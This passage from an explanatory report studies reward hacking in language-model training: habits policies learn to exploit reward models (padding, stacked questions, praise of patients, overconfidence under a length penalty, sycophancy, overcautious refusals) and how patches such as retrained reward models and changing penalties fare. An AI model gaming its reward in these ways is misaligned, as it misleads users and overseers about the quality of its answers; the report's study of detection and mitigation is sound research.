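| Values inherited from the base model | None in the usual lists | None |
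| Meaningless text | None in the usual lists | None |

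## What policies do after a known exploit has been patched

To find out whether a patch works, a developer has to train a policy against the patched reward and examine what the policy writes. Two studies from 2026 did this. Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on pairs that targeted habits their policy had exploited. *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Lamparth and colleagues, added a length penalty to a reward and measured what else changed. Neither study used edited pairs, so both provide only indirect evidence of what such pairs can achieve.

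### Retraining against twenty known habits

The counselling policy that came to open about 60% of its replies with "Okay" had many other habits. Baldo and colleagues used a language model to list 20 of them over 200 training steps. Most made replies longer, such as restating what the patient had just said, explaining the science behind an exercise without being asked, or asking several questions at once. By the end of ordinary training, over 90% of replies showed at least one listed habit, and the average reply showed more than four.

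In one conversation, a patient said that irritation "kinda took over". The policy answered with a recap of the patient's week, a reminder of a family brunch that morning and three bulleted suggestions. A policy trained with penalties for the listed habits instead asked what that had looked like in the moment.

To patch the reward model, the researchers added the roughly 15,000 pairs described earlier to the original data and trained a new one. Each pair set a response with none of the 20 habits against a response with at least one.

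The patched reward model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% before the patch. A policy trained against it again improved and then declined on MindEval, the outside counselling benchmark, while its reward kept rising.

About half of the 15 habits found with the new reward model closely match old ones, although Baldo and colleagues describe the exploits from this run as mostly different from the earlier ones. Both lists include long restatements before a question, unrequested explanations, and "stacked multi-part questions", which has the same name on both. Other habits are new, such as telling patients that their remarks are "really useful".

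The policy also developed a new habit of sometimes closing a conversation with a single word or fragment, such as "Night." This may be overcorrection, since most of the targeted habits made replies longer. The researchers do not report how often each old habit occurred under the new reward model, so the pairs may have made some of those habits less frequent without removing them.

### How the choice of pairs may have kept other exploits alive

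Every preferred response had to score in the old reward model's top quarter. A response can reach that score through quality or through a habit that nobody has listed. If quality and one unlisted habit vary independently and count equally in the old score, responses in the top quarter average 0.9 standard deviations above the mean in both. The rejected responses did not have to meet this threshold, so the new pairs would train the reward model to penalize the listed habits and reward the unlisted one.

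Edited pairs would avoid this problem. If a developer writes a listed habit into a good response, the unlisted habit is the same in both versions, so training on the pair neither strengthens nor weakens it.

The nearly unchanged test accuracy is poor evidence of whether the policy changed, because a retrained reward model can produce a noticeably different policy while scoring about the same on the test set. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Shen and colleagues in which fine-tuning a reward model on contrasting instructions changed its test accuracy by at most one point. Human raters still found the resulting policy more useful (57.8% against 50.9%), although this was a single run.

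### Penalties that change during training

The main proposal of Baldo and colleagues, called Dynalize, leaves the reward model as it is and subtracts penalties from its score:

reward = r(response) − 0.5 × (number of listed habits in the response)

Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and looks for faults in those that scored above the average for their prompt. It can add one fault at a time to a list, and only if it finds that fault in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model checks every new response against the list. A fault is removed from the list when none of the sampled responses shows it.

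Suppose one reply scores 1.2 but opens with filler and asks two questions at once, while a plainer reply scores 0.8. If both habits are penalised, the first reply's reward falls to 0.2, so training now favours the plainer one.

The researchers also tested the method on fiction. MindEval runs from 1 to 6 and the fiction benchmark from 0 to 100:

| Task | Reward | Best score | Score after 200 steps |
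|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Fiction | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Fiction | With changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the best score and made the later decline much smaller, but did not eliminate it. The language model GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the counselling conversations, so it might have favoured replies that avoided the faults it had listed. Scores from two other judges showed gaps at least as large. About half of the counselling gain late in training came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which measures whether replies sound natural rather than formulaic. The penalties target formulaic replies most directly, but scores on the other four criteria rose too.

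Dynalize can act only on habits that have already appeared. For example, the share of replies starting with "Okay" grew just as it did without penalties until a penalty explicitly covering it was added. Checking every response takes extra computation, but the developer does not have to retrain the reward model or restart the policy.

The penalties also apply only to responses, but a habit can spread to the reasoning. In ordinary training on fiction, the share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%, even though the reward model does not explicitly score the reasoning. Pairs made by editing responses would not target this habit either.

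Giving the reward model more context did not solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on conversations in which it wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model now received the policy's earlier replies as input, so it could have penalized the repetition. MindEval scores still rose and then fell, and several of the same habits returned.

### When a patch moves the exploitation elsewhere

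*Reward Bias Substitution* names one way a patch can fail. In bias substitution, a developer removes one spurious feature from the reward, but another spurious feature changes in the policy's responses and true quality does not improve.

To identify it, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies, one optimised against the original reward and one against the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any spurious feature other than the target changed:

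| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

In this section, "overcorrection" means any loss of quality without a shift in another spurious feature, whether or not the reward now penalises the target feature. The earlier sections use the term more narrowly.

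Contaminated success is easy to overlook because the policy has improved, but its new habit may become a problem later, for example if the developer trains the policy for longer.

### What a length penalty changed

Lamparth and colleagues looked for bias substitution in a policy built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained it for 600 steps with reinforcement learning against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score and did four training runs at each setting.

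They then asked the policies trivia questions from a dataset called TriviaQA and had them state the probability that each answer was right. The table also gives accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
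| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The larger penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the policy slightly more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Lamparth and colleagues class this as harmful bias substitution. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. A test of whether policies abandon correct answers when the user objects showed no significant effect.

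A length penalty could plausibly make the policy's answers more confident by discouraging hedges, which take up words. Fein and colleagues had also found that this reward model strongly favours direct answers over hedged ones. However, Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the policy's confident answers earned higher rewards during training.

Most of the increase in overconfidence came from lost accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and the fall in accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that. The penalty may therefore have damaged the answers directly, with only a small shift towards confidence. Refusals would also lower accuracy, but the researchers did not measure them. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the larger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

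The policy also had little length exploitation to correct. Ordinary training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, and the larger penalty made them 22 tokens shorter than they were originally. The experiment shows that pressure for short answers can do harm elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about removing a strong preference for padding, which is what edited pairs are meant to do. A per-token penalty also discourages useful words, whereas the padding in a well-made pair adds only useless ones.

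The problem does not seem limited to this setup. Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained policies on three other base models with the same kind of length penalty, and win rates still declined late in training. The remaining exploit was overcautious refusals, although Miao and colleagues showed this only through examples.

### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

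Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, called the audit distribution. The responses that matter in use are those the policy writes after optimisation, called the policy-induced distribution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection.

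The proof uses a small linear model. Suppose the reward is

r = length + confidence + quality

and only quality truly matters. The correction removes length, which leaves r = confidence + quality.

Suppose the features of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. If w holds the reward weights and β is the weight on the KL penalty, optimisation moves the average features to Σw/β. Rewarding length therefore also moves every feature that is correlated with length in the starting policy. When the developer removes length from the reward, those side effects disappear:

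change in confidence = −Σ(length, confidence)/β

change in quality = −Σ(length, quality)/β

With β = 1 and every feature scaled to a variance of 1, four starting policies give four different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
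| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting policy's longer responses are less confident and slightly better. The reward for length had been lowering confidence and raising quality, so removing it makes responses more confident and worse.

All four cases use the same reward model, correction and test responses, so every score computed from those responses is the same, even if the developer knows the true quality of each response.

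The published proof assumes that length and confidence are positively correlated, so the policy becomes less confident when length is removed from the reward. This still meets the definition of bias substitution, which includes changes in either direction, although "substitution" is an odd name for a drop in confidence. The proof also holds if the correlation is negative, as in the table, and confidence then rises, which is more worrying.

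The proof applies to an ideal set of edited pairs because such a set would make the same correction, reducing the weight on length to zero and leaving the other weights unchanged. In the linear model, even perfect edits can therefore lead to any of the four outcomes, depending on the policy the developer starts from.

An experiment with two existing length corrections shows how a test-set score can mislead. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled the responses to all AlpacaEval prompts, post-hoc calibration cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04.

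But best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt. In those comparisons, all four newer reward models now favoured shorter responses, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. On grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of the answers that AllenAI-Llama-8B selected fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other correction, Fein and colleagues' change to the model's internal representation, did better, improving AlpacaEval results for four of the five models.

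Test-set scores still have some value despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which reward models with higher RewardBench accuracy tended to produce better policies. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Those correlations are strong enough to help someone make a rough choice between reward models, but not to confirm that a particular patch worked.

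The theorem has an exception. If the test responses come from the starting policy and the developer knows β, they can estimate how the optimised policy will behave by giving more weight to high-scoring responses. The estimate becomes unreliable when optimisation favours responses that the starting policy almost never writes, and many exploits appear among such responses.

### What to measure instead

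Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring true quality and every relevant spurious feature in both optimised policies. This follows almost directly from how the outcomes are defined, but it is still useful as a guide to what developers should report.

The recommended test is to run best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run with at least two starting policies from different model families. The developer should measure the policy's correctness, and the length, confidence and sycophancy of its responses, before and after the correction. The quality judge should be independent of the reward, or it may share the same errors. The developer should also report the standard deviation of the reward scores, since a correction can shrink every score without changing the rankings.

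Measuring the "relevant" features again depends on a list that may be incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a developer can claim at most "no substitution within the measured panel". A panel of length, confidence and sycophancy would have missed that the word "galactic" appeared in nearly every story. A language model that reads samples from both policies, as in Dynalize, could suggest more features to measure.

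### Thirty published corrections

None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to establish successful mitigation:

| Evidence | Number of works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| The policy improved, but the work did not report the necessary changes in other spurious features | 12 |
| No measurement of how the correction changed the policy's true quality | 13 |

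For two of the five, the evidence of a decrease comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own experiments with the length corrections. No surveyed work measured the confidence of an optimised policy, although a length correction could easily change it.

The survey does not show that most corrections failed. The 12 works with improved policies may include clean successes, but their evidence also fits contaminated success. Some may even be undetected cases of harmful substitution, if the judge that measured the improvement makes the same errors as the reward.

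The theory applies less directly to methods that change the training data. Lamparth and colleagues define a correction as an operation on an existing reward, but training on new data produces a new reward model, whose other weights may also differ. They expect the negative result to hold for the DPO version of these methods, but do not prove it. Comparing the two trained policies still works, because it does not depend on how the developer produced the second one.

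RRM's guarantee depends on its assumed causal graph and labelling rule. The harm from balancing lengths in preference data could come from overcorrection or from a harmful shift to another spurious feature. Nobody measured other spurious features, so the cause is unclear.

The policy results for edited pairs are ambiguous in the same way. Readers cannot tell from the win rates and lengths reported for Kim and colleagues' policy and for CROME's whether those policies also became more confident or more flattering.

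### Whether repeated patching converges

A developer could respond to each new exploit with another set of pairs. In a simple model, this eventually works. Suppose the reward gives equal weight to quality and three exploits, all four vary independently, and the developer always stops training at a KL divergence of 2. The policy then divides a fixed amount of movement among the features that the reward still values:

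| Exploits patched | Gain in quality | Growth of each remaining exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.00 | – |

Every patch improves quality but makes the remaining exploits larger, because the policy moves further along each feature that is left. If the developer instead keeps the weight on the KL penalty fixed, the remaining exploits stay the same size. In both cases, the process ends when the developer has patched all three exploits.

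This model assumes that the list is finite and that each patch removes one exploit without creating another. The one-word replies suggest that the second assumption can fail. The list may also be long. Lamparth and colleagues cite an automated audit of Skywork-Llama-8B by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), which found ten attributes that the reward model favoured but a stronger language model judged to be worse. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

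The penalty lists of Baldo and colleagues offer some evidence on whether discoveries of new exploits slow down within a single run. In fiction, the method found 11 habits in the first 100 steps and four in the next 100. In counselling, it found 11 and then nine. Three of those nine describe unrequested explanations much like those already on the list, so the count overstates the number of new exploits.

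Patched habits can also return. In fiction, the penalty for excessive length was added to the list at step 25, removed, and had to be added again at step 45. A developer who patches with edited pairs should therefore keep the pairs from earlier rounds in the training data.

Automated search can find new exploits to train against. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to look for exploits and retrained a reward model on the ones it found. Sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 34.1% before reinforcement learning to 43.1% after it with the retrained reward model, compared with 67.6% without the retraining.

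Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model only once, and Lamparth and colleagues did not test repeated corrections. To test whether repeated corrections with edited pairs converge, a developer could edit good responses from the current policy to include each newly found habit, retrain the reward model, and train a fresh policy from the same starting point. If the rounds are converging, each new policy should reach a higher peak score on an outside benchmark and decline less afterward. If one habit is just replacing another, the list of known habits will grow while the benchmark scores stay the same.
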